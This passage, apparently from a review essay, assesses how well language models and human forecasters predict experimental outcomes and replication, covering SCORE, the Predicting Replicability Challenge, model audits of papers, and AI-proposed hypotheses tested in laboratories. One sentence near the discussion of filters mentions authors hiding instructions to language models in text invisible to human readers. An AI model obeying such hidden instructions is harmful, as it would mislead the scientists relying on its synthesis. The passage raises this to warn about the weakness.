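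*SciPredict* (April 2026) is a harder test, with 405 tasks from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A laboratory can skip an experiment only if it knows the prediction is reliable, so this ability may matter more than a few extra points of average accuracy. Newer models may do better.

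In machine learning, researchers can compare two ideas by their scores on a standard benchmark. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that specially trained small models predicted which idea would score higher at least as well as leading models did. The scores came from public leaderboards and the papers behind them, so they are more objective than a judgement of similarity. However, attempts to rerun machine-learning papers have often failed to reproduce the published numbers.

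### Forecasts of unpublished results

Unpublished results are a better test because a model cannot have read them and journals have not yet selected them for being positive. Social scientists have many such results because they often register a study publicly before running it.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 play many different survey respondents, with and without the treatment (a political message, for example), and used the difference between the average answers as its prediction. Predicted and actual values for 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memory cannot explain the accuracy.

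Ashokkumar and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in 2026. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation can still be high because it depends on the order and spacing of the predictions, not their scale. GPT-4 could help a campaign choose the best of ten messages, but a researcher who used its predictions to plan a study would recruit only about a quarter of the people needed. Published effects in SCORE were inflated too, but GPT-4 did not necessarily learn to exaggerate from journals, since simulated people may react more strongly or more uniformly than real ones. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

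In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had more recent models forecast effect sizes directly. The models had no internet access and received only economists' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised trials. Vivalt scored each model on papers that first appeared after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, which had the latest cutoff, this left 862 effects from 21 papers.

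Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, but most of the effects were so small that a forecast of zero would usually have been close too. Mean squared error is a fairer measure. It was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers, and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The model's error was therefore about 47% lower than that of a zero forecast. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. For the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract that part, the model's error was about 62% lower than that of a zero forecast.

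The models also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The models in SciPredict lacked this ability to judge how reliable their forecasts were. The two tests differ in too many ways to show whether newer models have gained it or economics is easier.

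Vivalt guarded against leakage more carefully than most, searching for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports and removing papers whose results had already come out. The models recognised some results from the papers she removed but none from those she kept. Even after she discarded up to half of the papers, starting with the most accurately forecast, the models' forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the remaining papers as the forecast.

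The results used to score the forecasts are also more reliable than those in an ordinary backtest. Randomised trials with registered plans leave less room for selective analysis, though trials that were never written up would be missing. The sample may still make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and could match only 1,459 of them closely enough to a reported result. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when plans were longer. Literature synthesis usually produces vague early ideas, and their results are probably harder to forecast than those of a finished trial design.

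### From forecasts to faster research

An imperfect forecast can still raise a laboratory's hit rate. Suppose 10 of 100 possible experiments would succeed, and a model can pick out 50 that include 8 of those 10. A laboratory that ran only those 50 would have a hit rate of 16% instead of 10%. If it always had enough ideas to choose from, its speed-up would be 1.6. None of the tests above measured this gain.

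Experiments whose results are easiest to forecast also tend to be the least informative. Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results a model can already predict, and proposes concentrating on questions where the forecasts are uncertain. Luo and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of abandoning an experiment because a model predicts it will fail. If the model has learned an error from the literature, the experiment might expose it. One precaution is to rank experiments by the upper end of the forecast range instead of the average, which helps keep experiments that are unlikely to succeed but could show a large effect. In Vivalt's data, this would have replaced between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth, depending on the model.

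## Forecasting contests and audits: telling sound findings from unsound ones

If half of published findings failed, a reader who knew which ones would be harmed little, because they could discard those and combine the rest. Nobody can sort findings perfectly, but even a rough sort would help, so it matters how well people and machines can predict which findings will hold up before anyone has repeated the studies.

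Forecasters usually give each finding a probability of replicating. The most common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

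Small differences in this score can be important. Suppose a forecaster divides findings into two equal groups and correctly gives those in one group a 60% chance of replicating and those in the other a 40% chance. The forecaster would score 0.24. A division into groups that replicate at 72% and 28% would be much more useful, but the score would fall only to 0.20.

A second measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), depends only on how the forecasts rank the findings. It is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated got a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

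### Experts and machines in SCORE

Two SCORE teams collected forecasts from people. Replication Markets ran surveys and a market in which participants traded shares tied to the outcome of each replication. It treated the final price as the probability that the replication would succeed. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim and then combined their members' estimates. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but the teams could check them against only 37 high-powered replications.

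The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS, but these are each method's results on its most favorable metric. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 73% for Replication Markets, with a range of 68% to 76%, and 68% for repliCATS, with a range of 59% to 78%. Out of 37 findings, 73% is 27 correct and 68% is 25, a difference of two findings. The 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 37 is about 57% to 85%. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, well above chance.

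Three other teams built automated systems, including a market in which all the traders were programs. Because there were few replication outcomes to learn from, the developers designed the systems to predict what the human experts would say. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems' scores had roughly the same spread as the experts' but did not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

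In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 replications and had them trade on 30 SCORE findings in April 2023. The final prices all fell between $0.61 and $0.76 for a share that paid $1 if the finding replicated. The programs thus predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, but only 17 did, so they were right 57% of the time.

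The researchers also ran markets in which academics traded alongside the programs. They conclude that these mixed markets mostly did as well as the programs alone or better, as measured by the average gap between price and outcome. But the mixed markets predicted only 16 of the 30 findings correctly, one fewer than the programs. Fifteen of the findings also had a market with only human traders, who got nine right, compared with eight for the programs and seven for the mixed markets. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

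### A forecast from the p-value

Much of the useful information is in the p-value printed in the paper, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used a field's original test results to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, correcting for publication bias. They then calculated how often a finding with a given p-value should be significant again in the same direction.

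They checked these forecasts on 70 findings that also had prediction-market prices. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied in psychology at 0.243. The formula's overall lead is too small to matter, but a formula with no access to a paper's content did about as well as a crowd of experts who could read it.

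Under the model, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field. At p = 0.01 the chance is 23% to 40%. An 80% chance requires an original p-value below about 0.0001 or even 0.00005. Between 10% and 33% of the findings in the three samples met that standard. Most replication projects use larger samples than the original studies, so their success rates are higher.

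Vu and Faridani also show that publication bias does not change these chances. If journals select papers only by the strength of the result, they may print most of the findings with p = 0.04 and few of those with p = 0.20, but the printed findings at 0.04 are no different from the unprinted ones at 0.04. A synthesis system could therefore score a single paper without an estimate of how many negative results are missing, though it would need that estimate to pool results. The argument fails if journals also favour surprising claims, since those are more likely to be false at any given p-value.

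### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public contest for newer software, open to language models and any other automated method. The organisers gave teams hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They had to submit their forecasts before the replication outcomes were public.

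| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (results November 2025) | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points apart |
| 2 (early 2026) | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 (results August 2026) | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Claims replicated about half the time, whatever probability the software had given them. The organisers then released the outcomes as extra training data, and in the second round every team's best model scored below 0.25, which is better than a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. A preprint on both rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to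 63%. SCORE's human forecasters had an AUC of 0.76, though on a different and much smaller set of findings.

The extra training data and the second-round claims both came from SCORE, so the software may have learned something specific to that project. The third round is a better test because its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. Almost half the teams failed to beat 0.25, but their software still ranked the claims fairly well. The top-rated fifth of claims replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated fifth.

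The Center for Open Science attributes much of the decline to poor calibration, meaning the forecast probabilities did not match the actual replication rates. The teams had trained on rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, and their most confident forecasts in the third round were far too high. Poor calibration matters more to someone deciding whether a claim is reliable enough to justify an expensive trial than to someone who only wants to pick the best claims from a list.

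Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. The forecaster whose two groups replicate at 72% and 28% scores 0.20. A fuller analysis comparing the contest's software with SCORE's earlier systems was due in autumn 2026.

Even a perfect judge of which effects are real could not get a perfect score, because a single replication can give the wrong answer. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined the 13 criteria that SCORE used and found that, at typical sample sizes, none could reliably determine whether a finding had replicated. In Vu and Faridani's model of an example from experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers this chance to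 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. The contest scores may therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how well the software can tell real effects from false ones.

In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, entrants will forecast the results of randomised trials from the researchers' plans. The first round opens in December 2026, and the pilot has $500,000 in prizes.

### What a filter does to a chain

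In round 2 of the contest, 55% of the claims replicated. By the chain formula, a chain of two such claims would hold with probability 0.55², or 0.30, if the links fail independently. In the top-rated fifth, 78% replicated, which raises the probability to 0.61. But requiring both links to come from that fifth would leave only one chain in 25. Out of 1,000 chains, about 300 would be sound. The filter would keep 40 chains, 24 of them sound, and discard more than nine-tenths of the sound ones.

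This loss matters little when candidates are plentiful. A laboratory with room for 20 experiments could test only chains from the 40 that remain, and about 12 would be sound, compared with about 6 without the filter. If sound chains always gave true hypotheses and unsound ones never did, the filter would double the hit rate, a twofold speed-up over testing unfiltered chains. The speed-up over testing the scientists' own ideas could be larger or smaller.

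The loss matters more where there are few papers to combine, as with a rare disease. A less strict filter would drop only the lowest-rated fifth of claims. In round 2, this would have left claims that replicated about 60% of the time. The chance that a chain holds would rise from 0.30 to 0.37, and 64% of the pairs would remain.

With the round 3 figures, choosing only the top-rated fifth of claims raises the chance about 1.8 times, from 0.21 (0.46²) to 0.37 (0.61²). The true gain could easily be much smaller or larger, because the top fifth of 41 claims is only about eight claims for each team, and all the teams rated the same 41.

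The gains in both rounds are probably overstated, because the Center calculated the replication rates from each team's best model, which it identified only after it knew the outcomes. A laboratory would have to choose its model in advance. If a team entered three equally good models, one would score best by luck, and its top-rated claims would look more reliable than those in its next batch.

All the claims also came from social, behavioural or health-behaviour research. Literature-based discovery draws mostly on laboratory biology and medicine, where the replication rate may be lower and the useful clues may differ. If a filter in cell biology raised the replication rate from 20% to 40%, a two-link chain would still hold only 16% of the time, up from 4%.

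Filters may also favour unsurprising claims, just as requiring strong support does. In the experiment by Chakravorti and colleagues, most of the human traders said they relied on their existing beliefs about a claim.

### Support from independent groups

The contest entrants mostly worked from details of a single paper, but other papers on the same claim offer further evidence. In the comparison of drug and gene claims with an automated experiment, claims supported by several separate groups agreed better with the results.

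Danchev and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the automated experiment found an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance. They then reported how far each group's replication rate exceeded the chance rate, as a percentage of that rate. The 19% reported for claims with little support therefore means that about 60% of them replicated. For the most widely supported claims, the reported 45.5% corresponds to a replication rate of roughly 73%.

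The researchers say the 19% is consistent with the 11% and 25% that Amgen and Bayer reported. The comparison is misleading because the 19% is a gain over chance, while the companies' figures are shares of all the findings they checked.

The 60% and 73% figures also apply only to the 41% of drug–gene pairs that gave consistent results in the automated experiment across different cells, doses and times. Of all 51,292 claims, 55.6% matched the experiment in direction, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may reflect real biological variation, since a drug can raise a gene's activity in liver cells and lower it in skin cells.

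Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises the activity of gene X, and another reports that X lowers the activity of gene Y. The drug should then lower the activity of Y. If both effects are real and each paper has a 60% chance of giving the right direction, this conclusion has a 52% chance of being right (0.6² + 0.4², since two wrong directions cancel out), barely better than a coin toss. If each paper has a 73% chance, the conclusion has a 61% chance.

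Repetition does not explain all of the difference in reliability between widely supported claims and single-paper claims, because part of it was there from the start. Among claims that later gained wide support, the first published study matched the automated experiment 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that stayed in a single paper. Scientists may have been good at choosing which claims to follow up, or they may have followed up many weak claims, got negative results and not published them. Either way, a claim that has stayed in one paper for ten years deserves less trust than a new one, because other groups have had time to confirm it and none has published a confirmation.

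Claims were also more likely to replicate when their supporting papers were more independent of one another. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose supporting papers had the least overlap in authors as for those with the most, and the ratio for overlap in methods was nearly the same. In an earlier version of the study, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans estimated that widely supported claims were about 45% more likely to replicate if a decentralised community had studied them. The number of supporting papers and the degree of centralisation captured most of this information, so a synthesis system might not need to compare methods sections.

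Belikov and colleagues found a similar pattern for claims that one gene regulates another. Their models predicted fairly well whether a paper had the direction of a real effect right, with an AUC of 0.77 for claims from one text-reading program and 0.74 for claims from another. The AUC fell to 0.58 and 0.54 when the models had to predict whether the automated experiment would show a consistent effect at all. Someone combining papers needs to know whether there is a consistent effect before considering its direction, and the structure of the literature barely helps to predict that.

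The two studies' findings on prestige differ. Belikov and colleagues found that publication in a top journal or by a leading institution did not predict whether a claim was correct. Danchev and colleagues found that claims in more prominent journals replicated somewhat more often, though those journals had published only a tiny share of the claims. Journal rank is therefore a weak filter at best, and using it would leave very few claims to combine.

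### Audits by language models

Software can also check a paper by redoing its analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, the paper and data for each of 180 SCORE studies. The model had to write and run its own code to test one claim from each study, five times. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies and reached the published conclusion in 80% of these. Its average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24% of the studies and within 0.2 in 50%. Two other models did about as well or slightly better.

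Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. The model reached the published conclusion in 95% of them, and the human analysts did so in 83%. This may be because the model followed the paper more closely, while the humans were free to choose their own approach. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, made almost no difference to how often the model recovered the published effect.

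This kind of audit is a poor filter for replicability because the model disagreed with the published conclusion in only about 4 of the 82 studies. If half of the 82 would fail on new data, the audit could identify at most a tenth of the failures. The full set has more disagreements, but the researchers used replication data for some of those studies because the original data were unavailable, so a mismatch could reflect the new data rather than a fault in the analysis. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the method for screening papers, not as a replacement for expert judgement.

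Language models have improved faster at spotting mistakes in a paper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on economics papers that evaluate policies, using a list of possible error types in such papers. In early 2025, the first models trained to reason step by step found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six, and in July one found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

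The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Detection was worse when a paper had several, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which papers a person should check. A detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms, since a checker that flagged every paper would catch every error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a checker finds 99 of them but also flags 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 189 papers, almost half of them sound.

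Even a perfect error checker would pass a paper that contains no mistakes but reports a false finding that arose by chance. The agents that reran machine-learning papers had the same limitation. Audits remove findings that rest on a faulty calculation or missing code, while forecasts of replication are more useful against chance and publication bias. A synthesis system could use both, but nobody has measured how much better it would sort findings with both than with either alone.

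Retractions ought to be the easiest case, because a journal has already decided that the paper is unreliable. A system that looks up each paper's current status can drop the retracted ones. A language model that answers from memory may have learned the paper from text that predates the retraction, and may keep using its conclusion. Even a system that checks for retractions can still rely on later papers and reviews that built on the retracted result, since these usually stay in the record without any warning.

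Filters also give authors a reason to cheat. Moving a result across the usual threshold does very little to improve a forecast based on p-values, because a finding with p = 0.06 has almost the same chance of replicating as one with p = 0.049. But someone who invents data can report p = 0.00001 and get an excellent score. A fraudulent group could make a claim look independently confirmed by publishing it under several sets of names, and an author could hide instructions to a language model in text that human readers do not see. The first two rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge could not test for any of this, because their claims came from papers published by 2018, when authors had little reason to write for such software.

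## AI systems whose literature-derived hypotheses went to the laboratory

A backtest scores a system on experiments that scientists chose for their own reasons. A more direct test is to have the system propose a hypothesis from the literature and then test that hypothesis experimentally. Only a few groups have done this and published the details, mostly in biomedicine. Their experiments range from tests on cells in a dish to large trials in patients, and in several cases much of the hypothesis had already been published.

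### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Of these cases, baricitinib has the strongest evidence. In January 2020, when COVID-19 had no proven treatment, the London company BenevolentAI searched for an approved drug that might help. It used a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs, proteins and diseases by relations such as "inhibits". Some links came from databases, and software extracted others from papers. A path through the graph is an ABC inference, usually with several steps.

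Richardson, Griffin and colleagues described the search in *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (2020). The virus probably enters lung cells by endocytosis, in which the cell's membrane folds around a particle and pulls it inside. A protein called AAK1 helps control this process. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked it strongly. The researchers rejected the cancer drugs among them because of side effects. They chose baricitinib, a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis, because an ordinary dose should produce a high enough level in the blood to block AAK1.

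Randomised trials then tested baricitinib. ACTT-2 gave 1,033 hospital patients the antiviral remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo. The median recovery time was seven days with baricitinib and eight without. In the much larger RECOVERY trial, 12% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only usual care. The RECOVERY team pooled its result with those of eight earlier trials, covering almost 12,000 patients in all, and estimated that the drug reduces deaths by about a fifth.

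Baricitinib works against COVID-19, but perhaps not for the reason that led BenevolentAI to it. The drug also blocks the JAK enzymes, which drive inflammation, so doctors prescribe it for arthritis. When Hoang and colleagues (2021) gave it to infected macaques, it reduced inflammation in their lungs but not the amount of virus they shed. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which also calm the immune system, save lives in severe COVID-19 too. The prediction that baricitinib would help may therefore have been right even though blocking AAK1 contributed little. Richardson and colleagues had mentioned inflammation as a second reason to try the drug, but rheumatologists already knew about that effect.

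Nobody could have published the exact hypothesis much earlier, since the disease was only weeks old. But doctors might soon have thought of a similar drug without the graph. A Brazilian trial of tofacitinib, another arthritis drug that blocks JAK enzymes, also found a benefit in 2021. The search probably brought baricitinib into trials sooner, by an unknown number of months. ACTT-2 enrolled its first patients three months after the hypothesis appeared and published its results seven months after that, so most of the time went into arranging and running the trial.

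### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google's Co-Scientist uses a language model, Gemini, instead of a fixed graph. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and several copies of the model then work on it in different roles, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. One copy reads papers and drafts hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a chess-style rating that rises when it wins. A fourth combines and rewrites the leading ideas, and a fifth collects the criticisms for the next round. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) calls this an "idea tournament".

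The ratings reflect the model's judgments and don't measure whether the hypotheses are true. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, the tournament's value would depend on its predictive validity, which here means how well its rankings predict experimental results. Nobody has measured this on a large set of experiments. The copies of the model were also trained on the same papers, so they may share the same errors.

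Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which accompanied the system's publication in *Nature*, presents the search for ideas as a major bottleneck in research. Dolan mentions a different bottleneck, which is that laboratories cannot test every promising lead quickly or cheaply enough. Co-Scientist's experimental record fits Dolan's description better, since each study tested only a handful of candidates.

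### Leukaemia drugs

The first of those studies looked for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. In the preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Google's researchers reported that cancer specialists chose five existing drugs from the system's suggestions, and that three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Other researchers had already tried two of the three, binimetinib and pacritinib, against leukaemia. The team then asked the system for candidates that had not been tried against the disease and tested three. One of these, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which helps cells survive stress.

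*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes the version of the experiment that *Nature* published. The researchers used four leukaemia cell lines and a non-cancerous line as a control. KIRA6 was most active against one line, KG-1a, and less active against two others. Thakur suggests that KIRA6 might work better against some types of AML than others, but one cell line per type is too few to tell.

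KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing, which is that doctors already know how a drug behaves in people. Sun and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that blocking IRE1α was a promising approach to AML, and had tested other compounds that block it. Co-Scientist's contribution was the choice of compound. KIRA6 may also have killed the cells by some means other than blocking IRE1α, because Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that it strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias.

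### Liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term injury. He told Dolan that the published results came from a single, carefully prepared prompt. It limited the search to epigenomic effects (changes in how genes are switched on and off without changes to the DNA) and specified his laboratory's test system. Peltz had therefore narrowed the problem considerably before the model began.

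Co-Scientist proposed treating liver fibrosis by targeting HDAC enzymes, the protein BRD4 or the enzyme DNMT1. In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against all three in organoids, tiny clumps of several types of human liver cell that can develop scarring in a dish. The HDAC and BRD4 drugs reduced the scarring, but the DNMT1 drugs did not, and one of them was too toxic to use. The journal version of the paper covers 25 drugs. Five were active, and researchers already knew that three of those reduced fibrosis.

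Peltz also compared the model's choices with a human's, which is rare in this field. He picked two other targets because they had more support in the literature, and drugs against them failed in the same organoids. Two of the model's three targets succeeded, but if its targets and Peltz's were equally good, both successes would still fall among the model's targets by chance three times in ten. The comparison also tests only one way an expert might choose targets.

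Vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment, attracted the most attention of the HDAC drugs. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which only seven mentioned vorinostat and two had tested it against the disease. The idea was therefore neglected, though not new. BRD4 was better known. Ding and colleagues had published experiments in mice in 2015, in a paper called *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*. In the terms used earlier for the products of synthesis, Co-Scientist did more finding than combining here. This was still useful, because a specialist writing a grant application on the subject told Dolan that the output surprised him.

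The journal version reports that vorinostat reduced one set of changes in the packaging of the cells' DNA by 91%. These changes are a step on the way to scarring, so the figure doesn't measure the amount of scar tissue. Peltz's group was still gathering data on whether the drug can reduce established fibrosis, which most patients already have when they see a doctor.

### Bacterial gene transfer

Co-Scientist's best-known success came after the relevant experiment had already been done. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside protein shells resembling the heads of the viruses that infect bacteria. Such a virus also needs a tail to attach to its target, and each tail usually fits only one species or strain. The cf-PICIs make heads but no tails, yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species.

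The Imperial team had found the explanation but not published it. An infected bacterium bursts and releases heads without tails, which pick up loose tails from nearby viruses. A different tail lets the same head enter a different species. When the team put the question to Co-Scientist, it returned five ranked hypotheses. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the top hypothesis matched the team's result.

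Leakage is an unlikely explanation for the AI co-scientist's answer. In Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa said the team had kept the work secret because it planned to file a patent. Penadés added that other AI systems given the same input did not find the answer.

The stronger criticism is that most of the answer was public. Penadés's group had reported in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements steal virus tails to spread. At the time, the group believed that a head could take a tail only inside the cell where both were made. The remaining step was to drop this restriction. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had received this paper. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the system received Costa's introduction and reference list along with the question. Someone who knows the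 answer tends to cite the papers that lead to it. The AI-selected pairs of papers in the GIANTS benchmark gave models a similar advantage.

Penadés largely accepts that the pieces were public, but he replies that specialists had seen them for years without putting them together. Decades ago, researchers had even mixed heads from one damaged virus with tails from another and obtained working particles. But biologists who study these viruses assumed that an infected cell releases complete particles, which kept his group from understanding its own results, such as experiments in which a cf-PICI copied and packaged itself well but never moved to another cell. A suggestion that ignored the assumption could have saved the group some time.

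This is a good argument for using such a system as a source of suggestions, but weaker evidence that the system understood the biology. According to Penadés, the output gave the final picture but didn't explain how or when heads and tails would meet, and when the team pressed Co-Scientist on how the particles could form, "the reply was crap". Co-Scientist did correctly name the two proteins that join a head to a tail as worth studying.

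Popular accounts unfairly compare the system's few days with the team's ten years. The 2023 paper was a product of those years, so a system asked the same question in 2015 could not have read it. The few days also included no testing. The researchers chose a solved problem because testing takes so long. Costa had first asked Co-Scientist how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another, and received five hypotheses. He realised that checking even the best one would take many months, so Penadés suggested a question whose answer they already had.

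Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper" than a technical account, and that other scientists could not easily repeat it without Google. Nobody can now repeat the comparison with rival models either, because the answer has been published. The other four hypotheses may eventually be more informative. Penadés's laboratory has begun to test one of them, that cf-PICIs also travel by conjugation.

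### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, uses experimental results as well as papers. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) call it the first system in biology to join hypothesis generation, experimental strategy and data analysis in one continuous workflow, although people still did the laboratory work.

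Cells at the back of the eye clear away debris by swallowing it. From its reading of the literature, Robin proposed that a drug that made them swallow more might slow the disease. In the first experiments, a compound called Y-27632, which blocks enzymes called ROCK, increased swallowing. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on. The analysis picked out *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. That result could only have come from the experiment. Thakur describes it as a clue to how the treatment works, not proof.

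Robin then suggested two more candidates, ripasudil and KL001. Ripasudil, an eye drop that Japanese doctors use for glaucoma, blocks ROCK, as Y-27632 does. After Y-27632 succeeded, a pharmacologist would probably have looked for an approved drug with the same action, so suggesting ripasudil was easier than connecting ROCK with swallowing and with the dry form of the disease. But Zandi and colleagues had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, in a study of the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina.

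Robin's developers have responded to the complaint that its idea was obvious. Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people who call the idea obvious in retrospect at least find it believable, and that what matters is whether it helps patients. The developers also acknowledged that it was no "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. Their reply is reasonable if the drug works, because an obvious treatment that nobody had tried would help patients as much as an ingenious one.

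Nobody yet knows whether the drug works. The *Nature* version of *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) added tests in cells taken directly from human eyes. These are better evidence than tests in a long-established cell line, but they measure how much debris the cells swallow, not whether people keep their sight. The drug is a glaucoma eye drop that acts at the front of the eye, so researchers would also have to find out whether enough of it reaches the back.

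Some newer projects depend much more on fresh data than on reading. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The aim was to make protein cheaply outside living cells. The test protein glows green, so each result was quick and clear. OpenAI reported that the robots tried more than 36,000 mixtures and that the best reduced the cost by 40%. An unreliable literature does little harm to such a project, because bad suggestions soon fail in testing.

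### Kosmos: reading, analysis and synthesis scored separately

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A user gives it a data set and a goal, and it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It then writes a report in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025) reports that an average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

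Those references made it possible to check the statements one at a time. Independent scientists judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79% accurate. The rate was 86% for statements about data analysis and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for synthesis statements, which combined the two into an interpretation. If each synthesis statement needed one correct statement of each other kind, and combining them added no errors, about 70% would have been accurate. The lower observed rate suggests that combining them did add errors, but there were only 19 synthesis statements, and the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy, about 34% to 80%, includes 70%.

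The judges also checked whether the papers supported each statement about the literature, which is easier than checking whether the statement was true. A statement could therefore count as accurate even when the papers were wrong.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three repeated results that scientists had already reached but Kosmos had not seen, and the paper describes the other four as new. All seven began with data that people had collected, so they do not show what reading alone can produce. Users estimated that the work done in a single run would have taken them about six months. They had no comparison group, and their estimate covers the labour saved on analysis and reading, which is only part of the time it takes to establish a finding.

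### When the answer can be checked

Mathematics shows how literature search performs when the record is sound. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, and the executive deleted the post.

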